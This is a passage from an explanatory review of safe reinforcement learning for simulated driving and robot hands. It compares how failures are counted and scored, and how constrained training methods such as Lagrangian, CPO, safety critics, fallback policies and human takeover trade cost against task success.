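Li and colleagues also trained two policies entirely from 36,000 recorded steps of human driving, in which people reached the destination 97% of the time. One policy used *behaviour cloning*, which copies what the human did in each situation. The other used *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which uses the recordings to estimate which actions lead to high returns and deliberately keeps its estimates low for actions that the recordings don't contain.

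| Method | Return | Cost per episode | Success rate | Cost per 100 of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, reward shaping | 327 | 3.38 ± 0.60 | 0.801 ± 0.040 | 1.03 |
| PPO, reward shaping | 197 | 3.33 ± 0.68 | 0.207 ± 0.052 | 1.69 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 ± 0.44 | 0.714 ± 0.103 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 ± 0.33 | 0.477 ± 0.114 | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 ± 1.02 | 0.210 ± 0.290 | 0.88 |
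| Behaviour cloning | 102 | 1.00 ± 0.45 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.98 |
| CQL | 156 | 6.82 ± 5.1 | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 4.36 |

Behaviour cloning had the lowest cost and was the only method whose average cost was within the limit of 1, although it was never trained with a limit. But its car reached the destination in only about one drive out of a hundred, so ranking the methods by cost alone would be misleading.

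The last column, calculated from the averages in the table, gives a fairer comparison. The return is a rough measure of how far the car drove, because the reward is mostly 1 per metre of progress. By this measure, the behaviour-cloning car drove about a third as far as the SAC cars, and its cost per metre was nearly the same as that of SAC with reward shaping. SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest cost per metre. The column is approximate because the return also includes bonuses for speed and arrival.

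The SAC-Lagrangian results support using a cost limit. Compared with reward shaping, SAC-Lagrangian cut the cost by 44% and left the return almost unchanged. Its success rate was lower, at 71% against 80%, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be due to chance. The PPO results are stronger evidence for a cost limit, since the Lagrangian version had a lower cost and more than twice the success rate of the other version.

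The results for CPO are much less certain. Its success rate was 0.210 with a margin of 0.290, so it probably learned to drive fairly well in some of the five runs and very little in others. Its cost of 1.71 was the lowest of the five reinforcement learning methods, but its margin of 1.02 means the cost wasn't clearly lower than those of the two Lagrangian methods.

All three methods with a cost limit exceeded it in the tests. They may still have met it in training, as Li and colleagues say SAC-Lagrangian did. A likely reason for the gap is that a policy can learn to avoid crashes on familiar roads without learning to avoid them in general. When Li and colleagues trained PPO on only a few maps, its cost on unseen maps was high even if its training cost was low, and training on more varied maps narrowed the difference.

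The number of training failures can reveal little about the finished policy's safety. CQL learned entirely from recordings, so it had no crashes during training, yet it had by far the highest cost in testing. Behaviour cloning also had no training crashes, but its test cost was about a seventh of CQL's.

By contrast, the episodic cost of SAC with reward shaping peaked at about the time it was learning fastest. That may be partly because a car that has just learned to drive forward at speed reaches more traffic than one that barely moves, so cost can rise as the driving improves.

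### How other simulators score a crash

Some simulators reduce safety and progress to a single score. CARLA, an open-source simulator with realistic graphics, has a public leaderboard for self-driving systems. A system's score on each route is the share of the route it completes multiplied by an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the penalty by a coefficient below 1. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced this rule with

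$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is a coefficient that depends on how serious that type is.

CARLA made the change in March 2025 because participants had found that they could score higher by stopping before the end of the route. In a simplified example with made-up coefficients, a car has four evenly spaced collisions over a full route, and each collision multiplies the score by 0.6 under the old rule. If the car stops halfway, after two collisions, it scores 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18. If it finishes, it scores 0.6⁴ = 0.13. Under the new rule with a coefficient of 0.7, stopping halfway scores 0.21 and finishing scores 0.26.

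This holds for any steady rate of collisions. If the car completes a share $x$ of the route and would have $n$ collisions over the whole of it, the new score is

$$\frac{x}{1+cnx},$$

which always increases with $x$. But stopping can still pay if the danger is concentrated later in the route. A car that has completed half the route without a collision has a score of 0.5, and if it would have two collisions in the other half, finishing would lower its score to 0.42. CARLA advises against comparing scores from the old and new versions, since the new rule generally gives higher ones.

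PufferDrive, a simulator documented by Emerge Lab, also combines safety and progress in its reward. By default, a car gains 1 for reaching its goal, loses 0.5 for colliding with another road user, and loses 0.2 for going off the road. A car that reaches its goal with one collision deduction therefore scores 0.5, more than the 0 it would get by staying put. The fixed penalty for dropped pens has the same problem.

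In MetaUrban, a simulator related to MetaDrive, hitting a vehicle adds 1 to a separate cost, and every step of a collision also deducts 1 from the reward, according to MetaUrban's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*. As in MetaDrive's safety task, the collision doesn't end the episode. Waymax, a simulator from the self-driving company Waymo, has a simpler collision measure, which is 1 if the car's rectangular outline overlaps another object's and 0 otherwise.

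### Who was hit, whose fault it was, and how fast

By default, MetaDrive assigns the same cost to hitting a traffic cone as to hitting an occupied car. Keswani and Bhattacharyya's recorded scenes include pedestrians, but hitting one adds a cost of 2, the same as hitting a vehicle or driving off the road. CARLA's coefficients can distinguish between types of collision. In nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving, one collision with a static object such as a traffic cone halves the score for that scene, while a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist reduces it to zero.

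nuPlan also considers fault, and only collisions that it attributes to the car under test reduce the score. These include hitting something stationary, hitting anything with the front of the car, and side collisions while the car occupies more than one lane. If another car runs into it from behind, the score doesn't change. This is a reasonable approximation, but it can excuse bad driving, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be partly to blame when the car behind hits it.

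Fault matters most when a simulator replays recorded traffic. The recorded cars follow the paths they took in real life, whatever the test car does. If the test car stops where the original driver kept going, the car behind can hit it. MetaDrive's manual calls such collisions unreasonable and recommends traffic that reacts. Motional's *2023 nuPlan Challenge* also describes them as false collisions, and reports that the competition's hardest round used reactive vehicles to avoid them. If the traffic doesn't react and every collision counts against the test car, training could make it less likely to stop.

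None of these scoring rules includes the speed at impact. This is a serious omission because a car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so a car at 80 km/h has 16 times as much energy as the same car at 20 km/h. MetaDrive reports the car's speed and the type of crash at every step, so a researcher using it could partly correct this without changing the simulator. But for a crash with another moving vehicle, a useful measure of severity would also need the cars' relative speed and the angle of impact, since two cars travelling at 80 km/h might brush against each other in neighbouring lanes or meet head-on.

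## How are failures turned into scores?

The record of a training run contains the reward and cost at every time step and how each episode ended. Researchers condense this record into a few scores, and their choice matters because one learner can look safer than another on one score and more dangerous on a different one.

### Five scores from one record

Suppose a training run has $K$ episodes and $N$ time steps in total. For episode $i$, let $f_i$ be the number of failures and $C_i$ the sum of the costs at all its steps. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the learner completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The five common scores are:

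| Score | Formula | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures | $\sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i$ | All of training |
| Total cost | $\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i$ | All of training |
| Cost rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{K} C_i$ | All of training |
| Episodic cost | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} C_i$ | Any $M$ episodes, in training or testing |
| Success rate | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$ | Any $M$ episodes, in training or testing |

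In the pen task, where an episode can have at most one drop, the total cost equals the number of failures. In driving, the total cost can differ from the number of failures if every step of contact adds 1. A single crash lasting ten steps counts as one failure but has a total cost of 10, the same as ten crashes of one step each.

Total cost and cost rate always rank runs of equal length the same way, since the cost rate is just the total divided by the number of steps. The cost rate is also linked to the episodic cost over the whole of training:

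$$\text{average episodic cost}=\text{cost rate}\times\text{average episode length}.$$

Ray and colleagues use this relation to check whether a run stayed within its limit on average. Their limit was 25 per episode and their episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the cost rate had to be at most 0.025. The same check can be applied to one of the navigation tasks that Mani and colleagues tested, where CPO had a cost rate of 0.0161 and a limit of 10. If those episodes also lasted 1,000 steps, CPO's average cost over training was 16.1 per episode, about 60% above the limit.

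### How early failures inflate a count

Researchers usually train every method for the same number of time steps, not the same number of episodes. If a failure ends the episode, a learner that fails early starts again sooner and gets another chance to fail.

Suppose the budget is 100,000 steps, and an episode ends when the pen falls or after 200 steps. Agent A drops the pen at step 50 every time, so it has 2,000 episodes and 2,000 failures. Agent B drops the pen at step 50 in half its episodes and holds it for all 200 steps in the rest. Its episodes average 125 steps, so it has 800 episodes and 400 failures. B is half as likely as A to drop the pen in any one episode, but it has a fifth as many failures.

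If $p$ is the share of episodes with a failure and $L$ is the average episode length, the number of failures in $N$ steps is

$$F=\frac{N}{L}\,p .$$

Going from A to B halves $p$ and makes $L$ 2.5 times as long, which together cut the count by a factor of five.

An agent that fails in more episodes can even have a lower count than one that fails in fewer. Agent C drops the pen in every episode, but not until step 190. Agent D drops it at step 10 in six out of ten episodes and holds it to the end in the other four.

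| Agent | Average episode length | Episodes | Failures | Share of episodes with a failure | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 0.0200 |
| B | 125 | 800 | 400 | 50% | 0.0040 |
| C | 190 | 526 | 526 | 100% | 0.0053 |
| D | 86 | 1,163 | 698 | 60% | 0.0070 |

C drops the pen in every episode but still has fewer failures than D. Which is safer depends on the use. If a physical hand had to practise for a fixed number of hours, C would drop fewer objects. If it had to attempt a fixed number of jobs, D would drop fewer. The cost rate doesn't help decide between them, because here it is only the count divided by 100,000.

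The distortion disappears if every episode runs to 200 steps and each drop counts once. Each of the four agents then has 500 episodes, with 500 failures for A and 250 for B.

For the same reason, nobody can convert CPO's 6,667 dropped pens into a chance of dropping the pen per episode without knowing how many episodes the training contained. A method with a third fewer drops may drop the pen a third less often per episode, or just as often but after holding it for longer.

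### Why researchers add up harm during training

When Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym in 2019, researchers had no agreed way to score safety during training. Some compared graphs of the expected cost by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. In papers from 2017 and 2018, Saunders, Pham, Dalal and their co-authors instead counted the total number of times the learner entered an undesired state during training.

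Ray and colleagues favoured counting the total number of failures during training. They described this total as a measure of *regret*, a term from learning theory for the loss that builds up while a learner is still improving. They argued that it should cover everything the learner did, not only its behaviour in separate tests. If a robot breaks 500 vases before it learns to avoid them, a test of the finished policy won't show that damage. OpenAI described the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

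"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, and calls this choice "nonobvious and potentially controversial". The total cost was an alternative, but it grows with the length of the run. The paper's runs lasted 10 million steps for the simpler robots and 100 million for a four-legged one, so their totals would have been hard to compare. The paper acknowledges that a long run can dilute early failures when they are scored by cost rate. If a learner has a cost of 1,000 in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards, its cost rate falls from 0.01 after 100,000 steps to 0.001 after a million, although the harm is the same.

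Another option was to add up only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues rejected this because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether or not they fall within the limit. With a limit of 25, a run with a cost of 24 in every episode would score 0, the same as a run with no unsafe steps.

The cost rate hides instability. A run that costs 25 in every episode and a run that alternates between 0 and 50 both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the second exceeds the limit of 25 in half its episodes. A score based on the excess over the limit would be 0 for the first run and average 12.5 per episode for the second. Ray and colleagues accept this weakness and prefer the cost rate on balance. They also publish a graph of episodic cost over time, which makes such swings visible.

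### Why driving researchers use the success rate

Li and colleagues prefer success rate to return for testing cars on unfamiliar roads, because return varies drastically with road length and traffic density.

Average return can rank a car that usually fails above one that usually succeeds. In a hypothetical test with nine routes of 200 metres and one of 2,000 metres, the reward is 1 per metre plus 10 for arriving. A car that finishes all the short routes but makes no progress on the long one fails once in ten drives and has an average return of 189. A car that finishes only the long route and makes no progress on the others fails nine times and averages 201.

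The success rate solves this problem by weighting every drive equally. It still depends on the choice of roads, since a car is more likely to arrive on a short, quiet route. It also counts a car that stops just before its destination the same as one that never sets off. Li and colleagues also define a *crash rate*, the share of drives in which the car hits another vehicle, and a similar rate for driving off the road. Unlike total cost, the crash rate counts a drive with one crash the same as a drive with five.

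A success rate is less necessary for the pen task because every episode starts with the pen in the palm and has the same time limit, which makes returns easier to compare. Mani and colleagues report the return and the number of failures for the pen task, and the success rate and total cost for driving.

### Why one score isn't enough

In Ray and colleagues' results, one learner kept its cost low by doing almost nothing. PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit in their 18 navigation tasks, but its average return was only 24% of that of PPO, the version with no limit. In the six tasks with the four-legged robot, it stayed close to the limit but learned essentially nothing about the task, and its return was 0.0% of PPO's to one decimal place. CPO kept 78% of PPO's return across the 18 tasks but went much further over the limit.

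The same thing happens in *offline* learning, in which a policy learns only from recorded data. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, a widely used benchmark that includes recorded MetaDrive drives. On its three representative MetaDrive datasets, the CPQ method averaged a cost of 5% of the limit, but its average return was slightly below the lowest return on the benchmark's scale for those tasks.

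Reporting a success rate and a crash rate together is much better than reporting either alone, but it doesn't show how often both happen in the same drive. Suppose a car reaches its destination in 70% of drives and crashes in 30%, and crashes don't end the drive. The share of drives that succeed without a crash could be anywhere from 40%, if every crash happens in a successful drive, to 70%, if every crash happens in a failed one. A researcher could remove this uncertainty by also reporting the share of drives that reach the destination without a crash.

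Two scores reported together may describe different policies. In Mani and colleagues' results, the success rate measures driving at the end of training, while the total cost includes every crash since training began. A high success rate with a high total cost could therefore mean either that the learner crashed a lot early on and now drives well, or that it still crashes on the way to its destination.

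### Which of two agents is better?

Each agent has two scores, so researchers need a rule for combining them. For robot hands, Geng and colleagues first check which agents meet the limit, then compare returns only among those. A small difference near the limit can therefore decide the ranking. This is why P3O lost to CPO on the Hand Over Joint task, even though its return was more than three times as high.

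Ray and colleagues also start by excluding agents that exceed the limit, but they then compare the rest on both return and cost rate, provided that the agents had equal amounts of training. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates. This avoids an arbitrary choice between them, but it often produces no winner.

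Offline benchmarks put results from different tasks on a common scale. In DSRL, the normalised return and cost are, leaving aside a factor of 100 for the return,

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon}.$$

Here $R$ and $C$ are the policy's return and cost, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task, and $d$ is the cost limit. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is below 1, and the best policy is the safe one with the highest return. On the MetaDrive datasets, a method called BCQ-Lag counted as unsafe because its average cost was 1.01, with a return of 0.51. CPQ counted as safe, with a return of −0.06 and a cost of 0.05. CDT had the highest return of the safe methods, 0.34, with a cost of 0.59.

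Dividing the cost by the limit makes a table easier to read but hides the original cost. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 for MetaDrive, whereas Mani and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use 1. A normalised cost of 0.5 could therefore mean an original cost of 0.5 or 20 per drive.

Averaging can also hide violations. Each figure in the main DSRL results is an average over three limits, 20 test episodes and three seeds. Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 per drive under each of the limits 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. This is below 1, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%. Ray and colleagues avoid this by setting the violation to zero whenever the cost is within the limit, so a low cost in one task can't cancel a violation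 in another.

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) still use the DSRL approach in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, and report that their method met the cost limits on every DSRL task they evaluated. They also note that a limit on expected total cost doesn't address violations at individual states. They call a state *feasible* if some policy starting there could avoid every future violation, which is a much stricter standard of safety than an average below 1.

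Some researchers rank safe policies less strictly by return. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights the safe policy with the highest return and any safer policy whose normalised return is at most 0.05 lower. This seems sensible, because a reader would often give up a little performance for a large drop in cost.

Another option is to divide the return by the cost. Ji and colleagues calculate this ratio from averages over ten tasks to compare different implementations of the same algorithm. On a single task, the ratio can rank a policy that breaks the cost limit above one that meets it. On PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.67 times PPO's and a cost of 1.35 times the limit, for a ratio of 1.24. FOCOPS met the limit, with a return of 0.84 times PPO's and a cost of 0.89 times the limit, but its ratio was only 0.94. The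 ratio also rises sharply as the cost approaches zero, so a nearly motionless robot can get an excellent score.

An example shows how much the results of these rules can differ. Three hypothetical cars take the same test, with a cost limit of 10 per drive. The fast car has a return of 300 and a cost of 11, the medium car has a return of 120 and a cost of 9, and the slow car has a return of 110 and a cost of 2.

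| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Limit of 10 first, then return | Medium, slow, fast |
| Limit of 12 first, then return | Fast, medium, slow |
| Return divided by cost | Slow, fast, medium |
| Limit of 10 first, then dominance | Medium and slow unranked, then fast |

The dominance row is based on the assumption that the cars rank in the same order by training cost rate as by test cost. Each of the three cars comes first under one of the first three rules and last under another. Raising the limit from 10 to 12 moves the fast car from last place to first, without any change in how the cars drive.

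*Trade-off curves* compare methods across a range of settings rather than at a single limit. Mani and colleagues trained CPO on the pen task with several cost limits and plotted the total cost of each training run against the return of its final policy. For methods that adjust a penalty, they varied the penalty's starting value instead. One method is clearly better than another if it gets a higher return at every level of cost. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much harm is acceptable.

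These curves are the fairest comparison when the limit is only a convenient round number, but they require many more training runs and don't produce a single winner.

### What a reader needs to know about a count

A figure such as "6,667 dropped pens" is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state the following:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of time steps | Longer training leaves more time for failures |
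| Number of episodes | It turns the count into a chance of failure per attempt |
| Termination rule | If failures end episodes, early failures lead to more attempts |
| Cost rule | One crash can add 1 in total or 1 for every step of contact |
| Cost limit | The same cost can be well within one limit and many times another |
| Number of seeds, and the spread between them | A difference between two methods may be due to chance |
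| Training or testing | Training counts include early policies that nobody will use |

A reader can use these details to convert one score into another. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, or 10,000 episodes. A cost rate of 0.025 in one of those runs means a total cost of 250,000, or an average of 25 per episode. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the total, so the robot did something unsafe in one step in 40, on average.

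## How do training methods reduce failures, and at what price?

Some training methods let failures happen and use them to steer the policy away from similar ones. Others block dangerous actions before they cause a failure, but this requires information about what is dangerous, which has to come from earlier training, a trusted policy or a person. Methods that block actions can reduce the failure count much further, partly because the count excludes what was needed to get that information.

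### A price that rises and falls

Lagrangian methods turn the cost limit into an adjustable price. The learner changes its policy to increase the return minus $\lambda$ times the cost, where $\lambda$ is the current price of one unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the training procedure compares the average cost with the limit and updates the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+K_I\,(J_C-d)\}.$$

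Here $J_C$ is the average episodic cost, $d$ is the cost limit, and $K_I$ sets how fast the price moves.

Suppose the limit is 1 step of contact with other cars per drive, the penalty is 2 per step, and $K_I$ is 0.5. A simulated car has learned to overtake in heavy traffic, which adds 10 to its return but also 4 steps of contact. Overtaking is worth 10 − 8 = 2 after the penalty, so training encourages it. The drives in the batch average 3 steps of contact, 2 above the limit, so the penalty rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1, to 3 per step. Overtaking is now worth 10 − 12 = −2, so training discourages it.

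If the car then stops overtaking and its cost falls to 0.5, the penalty weight drops by only 0.25 per update, to 2.75, 2.5 and then 2.25. At 2.25, the reward for overtaking outweighs the penalty again, so the crashes return and the weight has to climb again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports swings like this, or a slow recovery from an early overshoot, in most of the Safety Gym tasks. It also notes that convergence proofs for these methods assume that the penalty weight changes more slowly than the policy. Many policies can therefore break the limit before the weight catches up.

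Their remedy comes from PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, a standard technique for keeping a machine's temperature or speed at a set value. The ordinary update only adds up past violations. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current violation and another for any recent rise in cost:

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,(J_C-d)+K_I\,S+K_D\max(0,\ J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\},$$

where $S$ is the running sum of past violations and $J_C^{\text{prev}}$ is the previous average cost.

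In the overtaking example, let $K_P$ be 0.25 and $K_D$ be 0.5, and suppose that the cost has just risen from 2 to 3. The running sum contributes 3 to the penalty multiplier, as before. The current violation adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the rise adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the multiplier is 4 instead of 3. When the cost falls to 0.5, the multiplier immediately drops to about 2.6. The $K_D$ term can also act before the car breaks the limit, because a rise in cost from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.3 to the multiplier.

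In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the term for the current violation removed most of the swings and kept the return high. Raising $K_I$ also removed them, but it made the penalty weight jump between extremes, and the robot learned less.

The drawback is that there are more settings to choose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives results for different values of $K_D$ on two simulated car tasks. Raising $K_D$ from 0.001 to 1 lowered the average cost from 121 to 35 on the first task, but raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased the cost from 68 to 114 on the second. Tuning gets harder with several limits at once. In the *LOCU* (2026) experiments, only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Finding good settings takes trial runs, and published counts don't normally include the failures in those runs.

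### Limits on each update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO) has no price to tune. It looks for the best small change to the policy that it predicts will stay within the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta_k)+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le d,\quad D(\theta,\theta_k)\le\delta .$$

The numbers $\theta_k$ define the current policy and $\theta$ the new one. The vectors $g$ and $b$ describe how the return and the cost respond to small changes in $\theta_k$, and $D$ measures how differently the two policies behave. If a car averages 0.8 crashes per drive and the limit is 1, CPO rejects a change predicted to add 0.5 crashes and searches for one predicted to add at most 0.2. If the policy already exceeds the limit and no small change would fix that, CPO makes a change that only reduces the cost.

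In theory, CPO keeps every policy close to the limit if the first policy meets it. A hand that starts with random movements drops the pen far too often to meet the limit, and because CPO can make only small changes to the policy, the hand keeps dropping pens too often while the rate gradually falls.

CPO also has to estimate the failure rate from a sample of episodes. Suppose the limit is 0.1 drops per episode and the true rate is 0.15. A batch of 50 episodes will contain 5 drops or fewer about one time in five, and CPO will treat the policy as within the limit.

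CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) is simpler. It checks the estimated cost before each update. If the cost exceeds the limit by more than a small tolerance, the update only reduces the cost. Otherwise, it only increases the return. With a limit of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, a batch with an average cost of 1.4 leads to a cost-reducing update, while a batch with an average of 1.05 leads to a return-increasing one. This avoids the delay caused by a penalty weight that adjusts slowly, but nothing discourages risk while the cost is within the limit, so the cost is likely to drift back up to the limit.

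### A budget that the learner can see

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) found that, on a simulated double pendulum, CPO and a Lagrangian method met an average limit by acting riskily from some starting positions and cautiously from others.

Their method, Sauté RL, gives each episode its own budget and includes the fraction remaining in the policy's input. With a limit of 10 steps of contact, a car that has had 4 has 0.6 of its budget left. Once the car exceeds its budget, the learner gets a fixed penalty at every remaining step, regardless of what it does. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the input, the pendulum policy became too cautious and left part of its budget unused.

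An infinite penalty would in theory rule out exceeding the budget, but in practice the penalty has to be finite, and making it very large caused numerical problems and more violations. In the Safety Gym tasks, most episodes of the trained policy stayed within budget, but in a few it gave up much of its return to stay safe. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't address violations during training, since the learner still has to exceed the budget many times to discover what uses it up.

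A driving experiment indicates how much methods with a cost limit reduce the number of failures during training. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, trained cars in the MetaDrive simulator for a million steps each and counted each collision as one failure.

| Method | Violations in training | Success rate in testing |
|---|---|---|
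| PPO, reward shaping | 24,340 ± 3,560 | 0.69 ± 0.08 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 11,640 ± 4,160 | 0.51 ± 0.17 |
| CPO | 4,360 ± 2,220 | 0.21 ± 0.29 |
| SAC, reward shaping | 2,760 ± 950 | 0.82 ± 0.18 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,840 ± 490 | 0.73 ± 0.29 |

An adjustable penalty cut violations by about half for PPO and about a third for SAC, but the average success rate was lower in both cases. The choice of PPO or SAC mattered more than whether the penalty was fixed or adjustable. SAC with a fixed penalty (reward shaping) had less than a quarter of the violations of PPO with an adjustable one (PPO-Lagrangian), probably because SAC learns more from the same amount of practice.

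### Rejecting risky actions

A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one with the rule

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{I}(s)+\big(1-\mathbb{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{I}(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The method draws several possible actions from the policy, discards any with an estimate above a threshold, and picks one of the rest. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest estimate.

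The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the critic can detect a drop. The default settings were a discount of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1. If an action makes a drop certain in six steps, its correct estimate is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, and the method rejects it. If the drop is seven steps away, the estimate is about 0.08 and the method allows the action. With these settings, the critic can detect that a cube is about to slip, but not that a bad grip will lead to a slip much later.

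Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Shadow Hand that had to rotate a cube. The hand first practised quarter turns for a million steps, during which drops were acceptable. It then had 500,000 steps to learn turns 50% larger, while the critic rejected risky actions. It dropped the cube less often than with any of the comparison methods, but one of them, ordinary SAC, became better at the rotation. The researchers show the drops only in a graph, so the size of the reduction is hard to state. With the same method, a four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as with SAC, and learned more quickly and steadily.

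The proof that every policy in the second phase is safe requires an exactly correct critic, earlier practice that covers every situation the learner will meet, and a safe action in every safe state. The last condition is doubtful for a robot hand, because a pen that has left the fingers will fall whatever the hand does.

A critic also depends on drops being predictable. Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, found that many aren't: an object in an apparently stable grasp can slip after a barely visible change in finger motion. Their filter, a second network trained on top of a finished policy, makes a small correction to every action instead of waiting for a warning. Its reward at each step is

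$$r_t=\frac{1}{1+w\,\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2/16},$$

where $\delta_t$ is the correction to the hand's 16 joint commands. The episode ends if the object falls, so the filter earns most by preventing drops with small corrections. Lowering the weight $w$ makes large corrections cheaper and the hand more cautious.

They compared this filter with two that use a critic, on a simulated hand moving a rubber duck through a series of target positions.

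| Filter | Targets reached | Targets with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1% |
| Small correction to every action | 91.3% | 4.5% |
| Critic, gradual adjustment | 82.0% | 4.8% |
| Critic, sudden switch to a fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% |

On a physical hand with four objects, the correcting filter cut drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 targets, but the hand reached 44 fewer targets. That is between three and four more missed targets for each drop avoided. The filter has no information about the target, so it can't distinguish risks that help the hand reach it from risks that don't. These counts cover only the finished policy, which had already dropped objects many more times during training in simulation.

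A designer can also limit the available actions from the start. *Learning Stable In-Grasp Manipulation in a Non-Dropping Action Space* (2026) does this with a robot hand, on the view that a stable grip shouldn't depend on reinforcement learning alone. The drawback here is the engineering needed to work out which actions are stable.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Instead of looking for a safer version of a risky action, a method can hand control to a policy that it already trusts. This is how Wendl and colleagues protected their remote-controlled car. Their rule lets the new policy act at step $t$ only if

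$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The first term is the cost so far in the episode. The second is a deliberately high estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the new action and then follows the cautious policy. If the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and there is no discounting, an action with an estimated future cost of 5 is allowed. If the estimate is 7, the car follows the cautious policy instead.

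The new policy does much of its practice in a learned model of the world. In this model, an episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned. The new policy therefore benefits from avoiding a handover only when it can do better by itself. Crashes in the learned model aren't included in the failure count.

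Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the average cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They assume that the cautious policy is safe in every version of the world that fits what the designers know at the start, and that the learned model's margins of error contain the true dynamics. They also assume that the dynamics and the cost change at no more than a known rate. A yes-or-no cost breaks that last assumption, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a pen passes a certain height or two cars touch. The proof therefore doesn't cover tasks with such a cost, though the method may still work well on them.

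Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, tested fallback on a simulated cart balancing a pole and on a simulated drone. Neither can simply stop when in danger, because even doing nothing leads to a mistake, such as a fallen pole or a drone that tilts too far.

Training began with a safety policy that learned to return the machine to a stable condition. A second policy then learned to reach target positions, with the safety policy ready to take over. For the cart, the safety policy took control when its pessimistic estimate of the time needed to reach stability rose above 70 steps, and returned control when the estimate fell below 30.

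The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run and the drone at most 7, and some runs had none. An ordinary method with no protection made far more. But the protected cart reached only about 70% of its targets, compared with about 98% for the ordinary method. Some targets were close to the edge of the permitted track, and the safety policy kept the cart away from them. The drone's success rate was almost the same as the ordinary method's, though it varied more between runs.

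When the safety policy took over earlier, above 30 steps instead of 70, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few of its targets. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues picked the version of their method with the fewest mistakes for each machine. The version they recommend as a default for both made up to 10 mistakes with the drone, which is a fairer figure for someone starting on a new machine.

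### Letting a person take over

Li, Peng and Zhou proposed Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), in which a person watches a simulated car learn, with both hands on a steering wheel, and takes control when the car gets into danger. The simulator gives the car no reward or cost. When the person takes over, training raises the estimated value of the person's action and lowers the estimated value of the action the car had chosen.

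This alone would teach the car to rely on being rescued. In a test without any charge for takeovers, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination. HACO therefore charges the car at the start of each takeover:

$$C=1-\cos(a_{\text{car}},a_{\text{human}}).$$

The penalty is 0 if the person's and the car's actions point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions. People often react late, when the car has already begun to correct itself, and the penalty is then small. When the penalty was fixed at 1, the car learned to stay where it started.

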